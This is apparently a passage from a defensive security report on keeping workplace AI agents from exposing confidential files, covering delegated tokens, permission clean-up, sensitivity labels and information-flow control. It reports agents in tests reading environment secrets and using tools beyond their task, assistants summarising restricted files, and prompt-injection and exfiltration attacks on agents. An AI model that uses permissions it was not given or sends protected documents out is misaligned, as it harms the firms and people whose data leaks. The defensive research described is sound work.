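Goel tested the idea with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, running each scenario ten times without defences. In the scenario about ambient authority, the agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs, accessing secrets stored in its environment. Another scenario required only reading and writing files, but in four of the ten runs the agent went beyond the task, for example by using its more powerful command tool. Ten runs per scenario with one model can't give a reliable rate. They do show that an agent may use permissions it doesn't need even without a malicious user, so defenders shouldn't assume that spare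 permissions will go unused.

### How token exchange carries the user's identity to the tool

To make delegated permissions work, each tool needs to know who is really asking. One way is a standard for token exchange, RFC 8693, which extends OAuth, the usual method for letting one program act for a user on another service. A token is a signed digital pass, normally with an expiry time. The exchange works like this:

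1. The analyst signs in, and the firm's identity service issues a token with her name on it.
2. The agent receives her request along with the token. It shows the token to the identity service, proves its own identity, and names the tool it wants to use.
3. The service checks whether this agent may act for her. If so, it issues a new token that works only for that tool and can carry fewer permissions than the first.
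4. The agent passes the new token to the tool. The tool reads that the request comes from the analyst through this agent, and checks what she may open.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes an "act" field, which records who is acting for whom and can hold a whole chain of agents, and a "may_act" field, which limits who may act for a given person.

The simpler alternative is to let the agent use the analyst's own token, which also gives R = U. But as FedScoop explains, the log then shows only that her account opened a file, not whether she or an agent acting for her opened it. With token exchange, the log can include both the analyst's name and the agent's.

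The method fails if the tool checks the agent's account but not the analyst's name. It is also hard to use for scheduled tasks, because nobody is signed in when a report runs at six in the morning, and a builder may be tempted to use a fixed account instead. Goel adds that companies need extra infrastructure to manage the tokens, and that narrow tokens can complicate work that spans several systems.

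### Ten misconfigurations in Copilot Studio

In February 2026 Microsoft published a list of ten mistakes that its security researchers had seen in agents built with Copilot Studio. Nine of them correspond to an entry in the inventory:

| Inventory entry | Misconfigurations |
|---|---|
| Owner | The owner has left the company; nobody uses the agent, or one of its connections, any more |
| Users | The agent is open to the whole company or to very broad groups; it doesn't require sign-in |
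| Outbound channels | It can email data out; it makes risky direct web requests, for example without encryption |
| Credentials and sources | It works with its builder's credentials; its settings contain passwords or keys; it has tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside systems, that nobody reviews |

The tenth is an agent that plans its own steps but has no written instructions about its purpose. Several of these mistakes often occur together, and according to Microsoft, the simple help desk agent has more than half of them.

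An agent that works with its builder's credentials poses the same problem as the finance manager's agent. Microsoft says that builders often choose this setting for convenience during testing, and that it is the default for certain tools. But Microsoft also says in the same article that Copilot Studio tools use the end user's credentials by default, and that a builder who changes this gets a warning. Defaults may vary, so the defender should check each tool.

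The warning is also weak because it goes to the builder. It will help the finance manager, who made an honest mistake, but a malicious builder can ignore it. Administrators should therefore restrict builder credentials centrally, which Copilot Studio allows. Microsoft also provides ready-made searches in its Defender security product for finding published agents that use their builder's account, and MCP tools set up the same way.

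The email mistake comes in two forms. In one, the model chooses the recipient and the content while it works. In the other, the builder has set the agent to write to outside addresses, perhaps for a good business reason, but nobody audits what it sends. Microsoft is mainly concerned with prompt injection here, but it also warns that any user who triggers such an agent could use it to exfiltrate data.

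Of the proposed remedies, injection filters and approval by the same user don't stop an insider who is stealing documents, but switching off the email action or limiting it to preset recipients works regardless of who makes the request.

Someone without Microsoft's products can still use the list as a set of questions. I would begin with agents that use their builder's account and don't require sign-in, because anyone with the link to one may be able to reach the builder's files without hijacking an account.

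### Research on bounded delegation

Larger tasks often pass through several agents, with a main agent handing parts of the work to others. Muruaga proposes a system in which permissions can only shrink along the way. Each agent gets a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the combinations of actions that are forbidden (X). When one agent hands work to another, the system combines their scopes:

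(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent keeps only the permissions that both agents' scopes contain, and it inherits every prohibition from both. Suppose the main agent may read contracts and send mail, and it delegates a search to an agent that may read contracts and customer records. The second agent can then read only contracts. A gateway outside the language model calculates these permissions and checks every action, so the model can't override the limits.

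The forbidden combinations are the most useful part for preventing document theft. An agent may be allowed both to read confidential files and to write to outside addresses, but if X, the list of forbidden combinations, contains that pair, the gateway blocks the second action once the first has happened. Muruaga proves that no forbidden outcome can occur as long as the list includes, for each such outcome, at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires.

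In one test on 544 simulated data thefts, the full list of forbidden tool combinations blocked all of them. After Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% succeeded. The lists are short. An office environment with 32 tools needed seven forbidden pairs and eight longer sequences.

Muruaga also tested the system in AgentDojo, a set of simulated work environments. The test inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the result wouldn't depend on whether the model resisted. None of the attempted thefts succeeded with the system in place, compared with 75% to 100% without it, depending on the environment and the type of theft.

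However, the system also reduced the agent's ordinary work. In the office environment, the agent completed 96.2% of its users' tasks without the system and 86.7% with it, even when a simulated human approved the actions that needed approval. If the completion rate fell by as much across the example firm's 40,000 daily tasks, staff would have to redo about 3,800 a day. The real figure could be far lower or higher, because Muruaga used only synthetic tasks.

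These tests assume an honest user and a compromised model. With a malicious user, three details of the design become important:

- Whoever starts the session declares the task. An insider can declare one that involves the acquisition papers.
- A declared task that explicitly includes both actions of a forbidden pair lifts the ban on that pair. Bans on longer sequences stay in force.
- The gateway keeps its history for one session at a time, so it doesn't connect a file read in one session with a message sent in another. Muruaga acknowledges this limit.

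Having administrators, rather than users, define the tasks and exceptions would remedy the first two, because the supplier agent would then handle supplier contracts whatever its user declares. This is straightforward for an agent with one job but much harder for a general assistant, which is useful because people can ask it for almost anything.

### What official guidance asks for

On May 1, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and partner agencies announced joint guidance that recommends giving each agent a separate identity with its own keys, issuing credentials that expire when the job is done, and checking permissions afresh for every request. The fresh check matters because a permission checked only at startup may have lapsed since.

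In August the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC wants short-lived credentials limited to the task where possible, and networks that refuse connections by default. DIGIT adds that each agent's identity should be distinct from those of human users.

The joint guidance goes much further in one sentence, advising organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A workplace agent that can open the acquisition folder doesn't fit that advice. A firm that wants to follow it could keep the folder out of C, the set of files the agent may touch, and let the deal team work on those papers without the agent.

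The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working on more detailed guidance. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do, and how to judge whether a user may see an answer that combines many files. A person may be allowed to read each file but not to see the combined information, and none of the three permission arrangements checks for that.

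The paper leaves out systems that only retrieve documents and answer questions. These systems can't send anything, but the problem with the builder's credentials applies to them equally.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., October 27, 2026) sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity that can be traced to whoever launched it. They combine delegation, least privilege, rules kept separate from the agent's decisions, and access checks that always give the same answer to the same request to stop a confused deputy.

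NIST acknowledges that existing standards and products don't yet meet every principle, so when a supplier says its agent follows them, a buyer should ask which ones. NIST is still collecting comments, according to NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Anyone searching for these documents should also try "SI", for "super intelligence", which US federal agencies now use in place of "AI".

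### What correct delegation cannot stop

With delegated permissions, R is never larger than U, so nobody can use the agent to open a file they couldn't already open. At the example firm, this means the junior employee can't reach the acquisition folder through the agent, and neither can anyone who hijacks one of the 1,985 accounts that shouldn't have access to it. Delegated permissions change nothing for the other 15 accounts, because the folder is already in U.

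If the analyst's account is one of the 15 and an outsider has hijacked it, the identity service issues a valid token and the file store correctly releases all 12 files.

The right defense depends on whether she needs the folder. If she got access through oversharing and has never opened it, the firm can remove her permission and she won't notice. If she works on the deal, she has to keep her access, so the firm must instead limit where the agent can send the files.

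## Reducing the documents a hijacked account can find

If the firm removes the analyst's access to most of the 39,400 files she didn't use last year, an outsider who hijacks her account can steal much less. Companies could have done this long before they had agents, but many put it off. Agents make it more urgent because they search by meaning, so an intruder can find sensitive files without knowing their names or exact wording.

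### Why search by meaning exposes old oversharing

A keyword search looks for the words someone types, while a search by meaning compares what texts are about. According to Microsoft, Microsoft 365 Copilot searches by meaning by converting each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the user's request the same way and returns the texts whose numbers are closest to the request's. In Microsoft's example, someone looking for an email in which a colleague praised a supplier's work also gets results with words like "elated" or "amazed".

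According to Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* (2026), attackers who hijacked a Microsoft 365 account used to browse SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, for folders with names like "Finance" or "Board", and search the mailbox for words like "confidential". They were fairly unlikely to find a board presentation three levels down in a forgotten site, even if half the company could open it. Now a single request to the AI assistant for recent financial reports can bring it up, although nobody has changed its permissions.

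If a colleague creates a link that works for everyone in the company, Microsoft adds the file to a person's search index only after that person clicks the link, but files on a site that the whole company can open are searchable without a click. A defender with limited time should therefore start with open sites and large groups, and deal with the links later.

### How much companies overshare

Security companies that scan their customers' systems publish the most concrete figures. In 2025 Varonis analysed 1,000 real IT environments with nearly 10 billion files (*Data Security Report Reveals 99% of Orgs Have Sensitive Information Exposed*, 2025). Its *2025 State of Data Security Report* (2025) found that 90% of organisations had sensitive files open to all employees through Copilot, and that the average number of sensitive folders open to everyone was more than 25,000.

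Cyera's *Announcing the Copilot Risk Report* (2026), based on hundreds of Microsoft 365 environments, reports that a typical one has more than 23,000 sensitive files open to every employee. Stone's *2026 Microsoft Copilot Security Concerns Explained* (2025) cites a finding by the security company Concentric AI that companies overshare 16% of their business-critical data, with an average of 802,000 files at risk.

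The highest of these counts is about 35 times the lowest. One company counts folders while the others count files, and each uses its own definition of sensitive. All three sell software that reduces the number, and their customers may be larger or less organized than most companies. The figures are good evidence that oversharing is normal, but a poor guide to how much a particular company has.

An IT department's confidence doesn't guarantee that sensitive documents are out of reach. In a survey by the software company ShareGate, described in HRD's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data*, 93% of IT leaders were confident that their Microsoft 365 governance was ready for AI. Yet 29% of the same organisations reported that AI tools had already surfaced sensitive data that should have been inaccessible.

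A company can measure its exposure by sampling accounts and dividing the number of files each one used last year by the number it can open. The analyst's figure for this ratio is 1.5%.

### Where the permission filter has to act

For delegated permissions to hold in a search, a filter has to exclude the files the user may not open before the search returns anything. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes how the company's engineers built one for a customer:

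1. When the software copies a document into the search index, it also copies the list of users and groups who may open it.
2. When someone searches, the system takes that person's identity and group memberships from the sign-in.
3. The search considers only documents whose list includes the person or one of those groups.
4. It passes the closest matches among those documents to the language model.

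Some builders reverse the order, so the system finds the ten closest documents and then discards those the user may not open. By then the forbidden text has reached the application, where it may end up in a log or in the model's input. This order also gives worse results. If the user may not open any of the ten, she gets nothing, even though the eleventh might have answered her question.

The filter must also cover titles and descriptions, because an assistant can use them to describe a file the user can't open. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* reports that in May 2026 its testers restricted a site to certain groups, then asked several assistants to summarize a file there on behalf of a user outside those groups. Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise did not summarize it. Claude Enterprise told the user that the file existed and gave a rough summary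 based on search metadata. Microsoft competes with the other three products, so a buyer should repeat the test, which takes a few minutes.

Copied permissions also go out of date. If the firm removes the analyst from a folder at 9 a.m. and the index refreshes at midnight, the agent may show her the folder's contents for another 15 hours. The Microsoft engineers suggest refreshing more often for sensitive material, or triggering a refresh whenever permissions change. Assistants that keep their own synchronised copy of a company's files have the same delay.

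### Removing access nobody uses

Removing the permission itself is the most thorough remedy, and it works against both the agent and an outsider who opens files by hand. Microsoft sells tools for this among SharePoint's administration features. One report shows how many people can open each site, counting each member of its groups once. Administrators can then ask the site's owner to review the list, or restrict the site to named users regardless of older permissions.

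Companies mostly grant access by site or group, so they have to remove it the same way. Suppose the 40,000 files the analyst can open are on 80 sites, and the 600 she used are on six sites that hold 3,000 files in total. If the firm removes her from the other 74 sites, she loses access to 37,000 files, or 92.5% of the total.

If the acquisition folder is on one of the 74 sites, an outsider in her account can't find it through the agent's search or open it with a direct link. If it is on one of the six sites she keeps, the outsider can still steal it as before.

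The firm still gains something in the second case, because other accounts lose access. Suppose 15 people can open the folder, of whom six work on the deal and nine have access through an old group. After the clean-up, an outsider has to hijack one of those six accounts, and the chance that a randomly hijacked account can open the folder falls from 0.75% to 0.3%. An outsider who finds out who is on the deal team, as the Binance attackers did with the wallet team, won't be slowed down much.

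The main drawbacks are lost time and annoyance. Some people will lose access to files they need this year but didn't use last year, such as those they open only for an audit or a lawsuit. If each of the firm's 2,000 employees asks for two sites back and each request takes an owner ten minutes, owners will spend about 670 hours on 4,000 requests. Before restoring access to anything valuable, owners should check with the person by phone or face to face, because a request from a hijacked account looks the same as a real one.

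Unused accounts are an easier place to begin, since removing them won't disrupt anyone's work. Veza, a company that sells identity security, reported in *Identity access research report reveals identity permissions sprawl has reached critical levels* (2025) that 38% of all accounts are dormant and that inactive users hold 16.5% of all permissions.

### Excluding sites from the agent's search

A review like this can take months. In the meantime, administrators can hide a risky site from search with a setting called Restricted Content Discovery, which Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* presents as a temporary measure. The site and its permissions stay the same, but its files no longer appear in company-wide search or in Copilot's chat.

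The setting still lets users find files they own or have recently worked with. It would therefore hide the acquisition folder from an outsider who hijacks the account of someone who never opens it, but not from one who hijacks a deal team member's account. In Microsoft's May 2026 tests, none of the four assistants found the file for a user without recent activity. All four found it for a user with some recent activity, although ChatGPT needed several prompts.

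The setting doesn't apply to OneDrive, Microsoft's storage for each employee's own files, or to searches made from within the site. An outsider who already has the link can still open the file. On sites with more than 500,000 items, the change may take over a week to reach the search results. Microsoft warns against using the setting widely, because Copilot gives incomplete or inaccurate answers when it has less to draw on.

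### Sensitivity labels the agent must obey

A sensitivity label is a mark on a document, such as "Confidential", that software can read and enforce. Companies can combine labels with data loss prevention (DLP), software that checks content against rules and blocks or reports what looks sensitive. In Microsoft 365, a DLP rule can block Copilot from processing files and emails with a certain label. According to Microsoft, Copilot then doesn't read the content or use it in its answer, but the item can still appear among the answer's citations.

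This control can help with the hard case in which the analyst works on the deal. She keeps her access to the 12 files, but the agent is not allowed to read them. An outsider in her account can still learn from the citations that the files exist, then open and download them by hand. A defender should also test whether the agent can attach a file it is not allowed to read, because a block on reading may not block attaching.

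Encryption can keep Copilot from using a document that colleagues can still read. A label can encrypt a document and let colleagues view it but not copy text from it. Copilot needs both rights, according to Microsoft. The person who applied the encryption always keeps every right, so an agent in that person's account can still use the document.

Labels work only on documents that have them, and Cyera found none on 97% of sensitive data. It also found that 83% of existing labels were wrong or too low. If that 83% holds for the sensitive files, only about 0.5% of them have a correct label (3% × 17%). Roughly 40% of the file types companies use, including CSV tables and ZIP archives, can't take a label at all. The firm can easily label 12 known files by hand, but it must label each file, because files don't inherit a label applied to their site.

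The rule also skips calendar invitations and emails sent before 2025, and it doesn't check files that a user uploads with a prompt. It used to cover only files stored in SharePoint and OneDrive, but Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that it would extend to other locations, including local disks, from mid-April 2026.

Another supplier's assistant may not apply the rule. When Microsoft's testers asked for a summary of a file that the rule protected, Copilot refused, but ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise all read it. Encryption protected files better. ChatGPT and Gemini couldn't decrypt an encrypted file in SharePoint, though Claude showed a decrypted preview in one of two tests. A company that uses several assistants needs to test its labels in each one.

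Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* rates the effort of setting up such rules as medium and their effect on users as high. The deal team would have to summarise its own papers. That may be reasonable for 12 files but not for every contract in the company.

### The Copilot fault of January 2026

In early 2026 this control failed for several weeks. Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential from users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, although companies had rules to prevent this.

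The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* uses Microsoft's alerts to reconstruct the timeline of a problem that led Copilot to ingest confidential email. Microsoft logged the problem on February 3, identified an error in its code and began to deploy a patch within three hours. A week later it dated the problem back to January 21. It is unclear whether that was when the faulty code arrived or when users first complained. The press noticed about two weeks after the first alert, in which Microsoft had described the problem only as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages". On February 19 Microsoft was still waiting for the fix to reach some customers.

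Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that the fault concerned emails the user had written, and that it "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". It added that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but that Copilot should have excluded the protected content. The support site of England's National Health Service suggested that the fault had affected the NHS too. According to GMX, the NHS told BBC News that the emails stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information had been exposed.

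The Stack says the fault bypassed companies' DLP policies, which seems inconsistent with Microsoft's description of those policies as intact. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether any data had left a customer's organisation or crossed internal boundaries.

Even if Microsoft's statement is correct, it reassures a company only about honest users. An outsider in the analyst's account has the same access she does to everything she has written. Her sent mail may include the acquisition papers as attachments, or a message to her manager about the price. The label rule is meant to keep such material from the agent even when the user may see it, but it failed to do so during those weeks.

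Tony Redmond, a writer on Office 365, told The Stack that the fault doesn't mean labels or DLP policies are bad, only that a bug stopped them from working. That seems right, but a company still should not rely on labels alone. It can also put a labelled test email in Sent Items and ask Copilot about it every week. This would have revealed the fault within days, so the company would not have had to wait for Microsoft's alert.

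### Access that expires, and limits on reading

A firm can also limit how long people have access to a folder they need. Suppose a six-person team needs a folder for a deal that lasts 90 days. If all six keep their access for a whole year, the folder is exposed through their accounts for 2,190 account-days (6 × 365). If access ends with the deal, that falls to 540 (6 × 90), a reduction of about three quarters. Someone other than the account's user should approve renewals, since an outsider who had hijacked the account would extend the access.

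An expiry date on access doesn't protect the papers during the deal, when they are worth most, and it interrupts work if the deal runs late. Many organisations also can't immediately revoke standing access that is no longer needed. The figure was 76% in a 2026 report by the security company Netwrix, according to Digital IT News' *Netwrix Data and Identity Report Reveals Gaps in AI Security Readiness*.

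A reading cap limits how many files the agent may open in one task. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, recommends recording each agent's normal activity, including its usual volume of requests, and a company can use that record to set the cap. A cap of 50 files would allow the analyst's summary of 40 supplier contracts, but copying all 40,000 files would take 800 tasks. With a further limit of 200 files a day, copying them all would take 200 days, or 15 days for the 3,000 files left after the clean-up.

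The 12 acquisition files fit under either limit, so caps stop bulk theft but not targeted theft. Caps have to count the passages that a search returns as well as the files the agent opens, or an outsider could read much of a library through search results. People with large legitimate tasks, such as a year-end review of 300 contracts, will need someone else to grant them an exception.

### Fix permissions first, or watch the agents?

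Varonis argues that permissions are the main problem. Copilot follows a company's existing permissions, so the same files stay open even if the company switches it off. Fixing the permissions leaves a hijacked account with little to find. Varonis adds that old monitoring rules look for dozens of file openings, but an attacker using Copilot leaves only a few queries. If so, companies that rely on detection have a harder job than before.

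Michael Bargury of Zenity instead advises companies to assume that agents will find sensitive data, and to "focus on detecting those activities and reacting fast". In remarks to Fortune quoted by People Matters, he calls keeping sensitive data out of agents' reach "a game of Whac-a-Mole", because agents act for users, work on users' computers and find data that nobody explicitly gave them. He also says in John's article that Zenity has seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it.

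Both firms sell what they recommend. Varonis offers software that monitors how people use data and automatically cuts permissions to match that use. Zenity offers detection and response for AI agents.

They do agree on some points. Varonis says that permissions drift back within weeks of a one-time clean-up, which is Bargury's point about Whac-a-Mole. It concludes that the clean-up must be continuous. A Zenity blog post reprinted by SecuritySenses calls least privilege (giving each account only the access its work requires) "foundational", and lists fixing agents with too many permissions among the most valuable quick improvements.

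Bargury is right that no clean-up will be complete and that some people must keep access to valuable files, but that doesn't mean detection can be fast enough. The security chiefs in the Trellix survey estimated that they need about seven hours to detect an insider incident, while an agent can send 12 files in minutes. Varonis is right that removing access protects a file even if nobody is watching, but that doesn't help with the files an employee needs.

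The firm should first remove the nine accounts that don't need access to the acquisition folder, which takes one site owner perhaps an hour and requires no new software. Monitoring the agent is most useful for the six remaining accounts, where it has to detect a theft before the files are gone.

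## Restricting where the agent can send documents

The six people on the deal team need access to the acquisition folder, so an outsider who hijacks one of their accounts can have the agent find and open the 12 files. The company can still control where the agent sends those files by writing rules that ordinary software enforces outside the language model.

### Why the user's request can't set the limits

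Some protective systems work out what an agent may do from the request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a language model reads the request and writes a list of permitted tool calls, including details such as the recipient. A separate program blocks any call that the list doesn't cover. The model can propose a new list while the task runs. The program accepts the new list automatically if it permits nothing that the old one didn't, and otherwise holds it for approval.

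If the analyst asks for a summary of supplier contracts for her manager, the list might permit the agent to read contracts and write to the manager. It would then be hard for hidden instructions in an email to make the agent message anyone else. But if an outsider who has taken over her account asks the agent to send the acquisition papers to an outside address, the list will include that address because the request names it.

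Progent also accepts fixed rules that a company sets for every task, and it checks those first. No request can override a company rule that forbids something. If no company rule matches a call, Progent decides using the list made from the request. A company rule that permits mail to approved addresses therefore doesn't stop mail to other addresses, so the company must also write a rule that forbids mail to them.

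Instructions to the model are a poor substitute for such rules. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested instructions that told the model to check who was asking and get consent before sharing private information. The attackers disguised their requests as ordinary work, so the model often failed to recognise that the instructions applied. Three attacks of this kind leaked between 43.8% and 75.6% of the protected items.

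Shim and colleagues then built FlowSeal, which intercepts every call that writes or shares something, however the model interprets the request. Leakage fell to between 0% and 3.3% across their tests. The agent completed 72.4% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of the other defences. The attackers in these tests were outsiders corresponding with an honest person's agent. An insider writes the request and so has even more influence over the model, which makes it more important to put the check outside the model.

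### Removing channels and fixing recipients

The simplest control is to remove the agent's sending tool. The firm's personnel agent reads staff records and sends email, but it could do much of its work by showing answers on screen. If 200 of its tasks a day end in a message, and staff take a minute to paste each one into a mail program, the firm loses a little over three hours of staff time a day, but nobody can have the agent email out the salary list.

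If an agent has to send documents, the firm can fix the recipients in advance. This suits agents with one job, such as mailing a weekly sales report to the same five managers. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft also suggests limiting sending to approved domains, and it advises builders not to let the model choose outside web addresses. The recipient list needs protection too, because if the agent looks up "the sales managers" in a contact list that its users can edit, an insider can add an address.

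A general assistant writes to too many people for the firm to list every address, so the firm would approve domains (the part of an email address after the @ sign) instead. Approving a public mail provider's domain, such as gmail.com, would let the agent send documents to anyone with an account there, including the thief. The firm should list customers who use these providers by their full address.

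A list of approved domains takes more work to maintain than preset recipients. Suppose 4,000 of the firm's 40,000 daily tasks send something outside, and 3% of those messages go to a domain that isn't on the list yet. If each of these 120 cases needs a five-minute check, checking them takes ten hours of staff time a day. That time should fall as the list grows.

A correct rule can also be lost when one system passes permissions to another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one person, Alice. The policy records both limits correctly, but the credential that the system then issues contains only a general permission to send mail, so the mail service would deliver anything to anyone. The mail service, or a gateway that every message passes through first, has to check the limits itself. That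 check can also cover messages that people send by hand, which a rule for the agent alone does not cover.

### Limiting the network connections of the agent's machine

Limits on mail aren't enough if the agent can open web pages or run programs, because it can then send documents out without the mail tool. The firm can run the agent on a separate virtual machine, with a firewall that blocks all connections except those to approved addresses. The separate machine keeps these limits from affecting the employee's own browser.

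Researchers have built finer-grained versions of this control. According to Zhou and Zhang, ceLLMate intercepts an agent's browser requests, and AgentBound confines the programs that supply tools through the Model Context Protocol. Controls at this level can catch traffic that doesn't pass through a check inside the agent's own software. But they work only on connections and requests, so someone has to work out which requests correspond to an action such as sharing a file.

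A list of approved addresses still leaves some routes open. If it includes a public file-storage service, the same address may serve both the firm's account and the thief's private one, so the firm also has to restrict which accounts the agent can use there. The agent must be able to reach its supplier's servers too, and in one of DTEX's simulations the archive went there. If the agent runs in the supplier's cloud, the firm can't install a firewall and depends on the settings the supplier offers.

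Strict network limits make an agent almost useless for research on the open web. The firm could give that work to an agent that can open any website but has no access to company files.

### Separating the agent that reads from the agent that sends

The same division works for the acquisition papers. The deal team's agent can open the folder but has no outbound channel, while the general assistant can send mail but can't open the folder. An insider therefore can't get the 12 files from the general assistant, even with a deal team account, and can't have the deal agent mail them out.

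As with any such pair of agents, the two must not share a folder or a memory. The deal team also loses some convenience. For example, the deal agent can write a list of open questions about the draft agreement for the outside lawyers, but a team member has to send it.

An insider can do the same by copying the deal agent's answer into an ordinary email. Separation means that a single request is no longer enough, but it can't stop a person from copying text from one program to another. The firm then depends on software that inspects the outgoing message.

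### Data loss prevention and reworded text

DLP software can recognise sensitive content by looking for patterns, such as a 16-digit number that passes the arithmetic check built into payment card numbers, or for particular words, such as a project's code name. It can also compare outgoing text with fingerprints of known documents, or use a model trained on examples of sensitive text.

The software might make a fingerprint by cutting a document into overlapping eight-word pieces and storing a code for each. If somebody pastes a 200-word passage from a valuation into an email, up to 193 pieces match, and the software can block the message. A 200-word summary of the valuation in fresh wording may contain no matching piece, even if it gives the price and the planned date.

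Before agents, thieves had to reword a document themselves to get it past a filter that looks for copied phrases. Language models reword by default, and employees use them for summaries all day, so much of what an agent writes will share few exact phrases with its sources even when nobody is trying to avoid the filter. Filters catch card and account numbers more reliably, because a summary has to reproduce them exactly to be useful. An offer price is harder to catch because it has no special format to distinguish it from other sums of money.

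A trained model can recognise that a text is about an acquisition whatever its wording, but it makes more mistakes. If the firm sends 4,000 outside messages a day and the model wrongly flags 1% of them, somebody has to review 40 harmless messages each day. DLP also has to cover the route the agent uses. If the agent shares a file from cloud storage by emailing a link, a filter on outgoing mail can check only the link.

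DLP is therefore good at catching careless copying and bulk theft of fixed-format records, but it protects the acquisition papers poorly because only a few facts in them are valuable.

### How information-flow control works

Information-flow control avoids the rewording problem because it looks at which documents a text draws on and ignores the words. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts it with access control, which works as a gate and answers only whether the agent may use a resource. The rules work like this:

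1. Every document has a label, for example "general" or "confidential", and every recipient has a clearance, which is the highest label that recipient may receive.
2. A task starts with the lowest label.
3. Each time the agent reads something, the task takes the higher of its own label and the label of what it read.
4. Everything the agent writes during the task gets the task's label, including files it saves.
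5. Before a message leaves, the software compares the task's label with the clearance of each recipient.

Let L(d) be the label of document d and C(r) the clearance of recipient r. For a task that has read documents d₁ to dₙ:

L(task) = max(L(d₁), …, L(dₙ))

The software sends the message only if L(task) ≤ C(r) for every recipient r. *SPA* (2026) traces the principle that sensitive data should not reach a destination without authorisation to Bell and LaPadula's model from the 1970s.

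Two levels are too crude for most companies, since a person cleared for one confidential project shouldn't receive papers from another. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a finer label, which is simply the set of people who may read the document. When a task combines documents, its label is the set of people who may read all of them. Suppose the six deal team members and two outside lawyers may read the acquisition papers, and 200 employees, including four of the deal team, may read a certain supplier contract. A text that draws on both may go only to those four:

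{6 team members, 2 lawyers} ∩ {200 employees} = {4 team members}

If an outsider using a deal team account asks the agent to email the papers to their own address, the check blocks the email because the address isn't in the set of allowed recipients. Asking for a summary instead doesn't help, because the summary has the same label as the papers.

### Where an insider could lose the label

The protection holds only while the label stays attached. If the agent saves its summary as a file and the file store drops the label, a later task can treat the file as harmless. Agents with lasting memory have the same problem. *SPA* deals with tracking information across separate requests.

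The label can also disappear when a person retypes or pastes something. In FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, users' messages count as trusted and public unless the company chooses another label. An insider could paste an answer into a new request, where it would count as public. The company could label everything that deal team members type as confidential, but then their agents couldn't write to anyone outside the deal.

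A third gap comes from the sending rule. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, a newer system built on FIDES. Prudentia permits a message if every recipient is allowed to read the data, or if the decision to send came from a trusted context, meaning one that no untrusted material has influenced. The second condition makes sense against prompt injection, since a user who names a recipient presumably means it. But it also lets the thief's message through, as does a CaMeL policy that lets users write to anyone they name.

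A firm that wants protection against insiders has to make the check on recipients compulsory. Costa and colleagues describe a stricter policy, which allows the agent to send data only if the recipients are permitted to read it and no untrusted content has influenced the send.

### One confidential document among thirty

Suppose a firm has cleared customers for general information only, and a deal team member asks the agent to tell a customer when an order will arrive. The agent searches for the customer's name and reads 30 documents. Twenty-nine are general, including the one with the delivery date. The other is an acquisition paper that lists the customer among the target company's clients.

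The task takes the highest of the 30 labels, so it is confidential. If the agent writes "Your order will arrive on Thursday", the software blocks the message, even though nothing in it came from the acquisition paper. The software can't detect this because a language model processes all its material together, and nobody can reliably tell from the outside which parts shaped a sentence.

This will happen often if agents read widely. If 1% of the documents an agent reads are confidential, and each one turns up independently of the others, the chance that a task with 30 documents includes at least one is:

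1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

The firm would block about 1,040 of its 4,000 outside messages a day. With five documents per task, it would block about 5%, or some 200. The real figures should be lower because confidential papers tend to sit together in a few folders that most staff can't open, but the number of documents per task clearly has a large effect on how many messages are blocked.

Researchers call the gradual rise of labels "label creep". In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it in teams of agents that pass work to one another. They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, marked some of the calls as sensitive, and counted how many ended up under the sensitive label. The simulation used no language model, so the results describe the rules and not how any product behaves.

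The arrangement of the agents affected how many calls ended up under the sensitive label. With four sensitive calls out of 20, a team that passed everything through one central agent had about 5 percentage points more calls under that label than an ideal arrangement, in which agents passed data directly and only where the task required it. Using more agents helped, and so did giving the sensitive tools to a few agents instead of spreading them around, which supports having a separate deal agent. Even the ideal arrangement left some calls under the sensitive label unnecessarily, and strict rules would then block them. Gregory and colleagues conclude that companies also need a safe way to lower labels.

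### Ways to block fewer harmless messages

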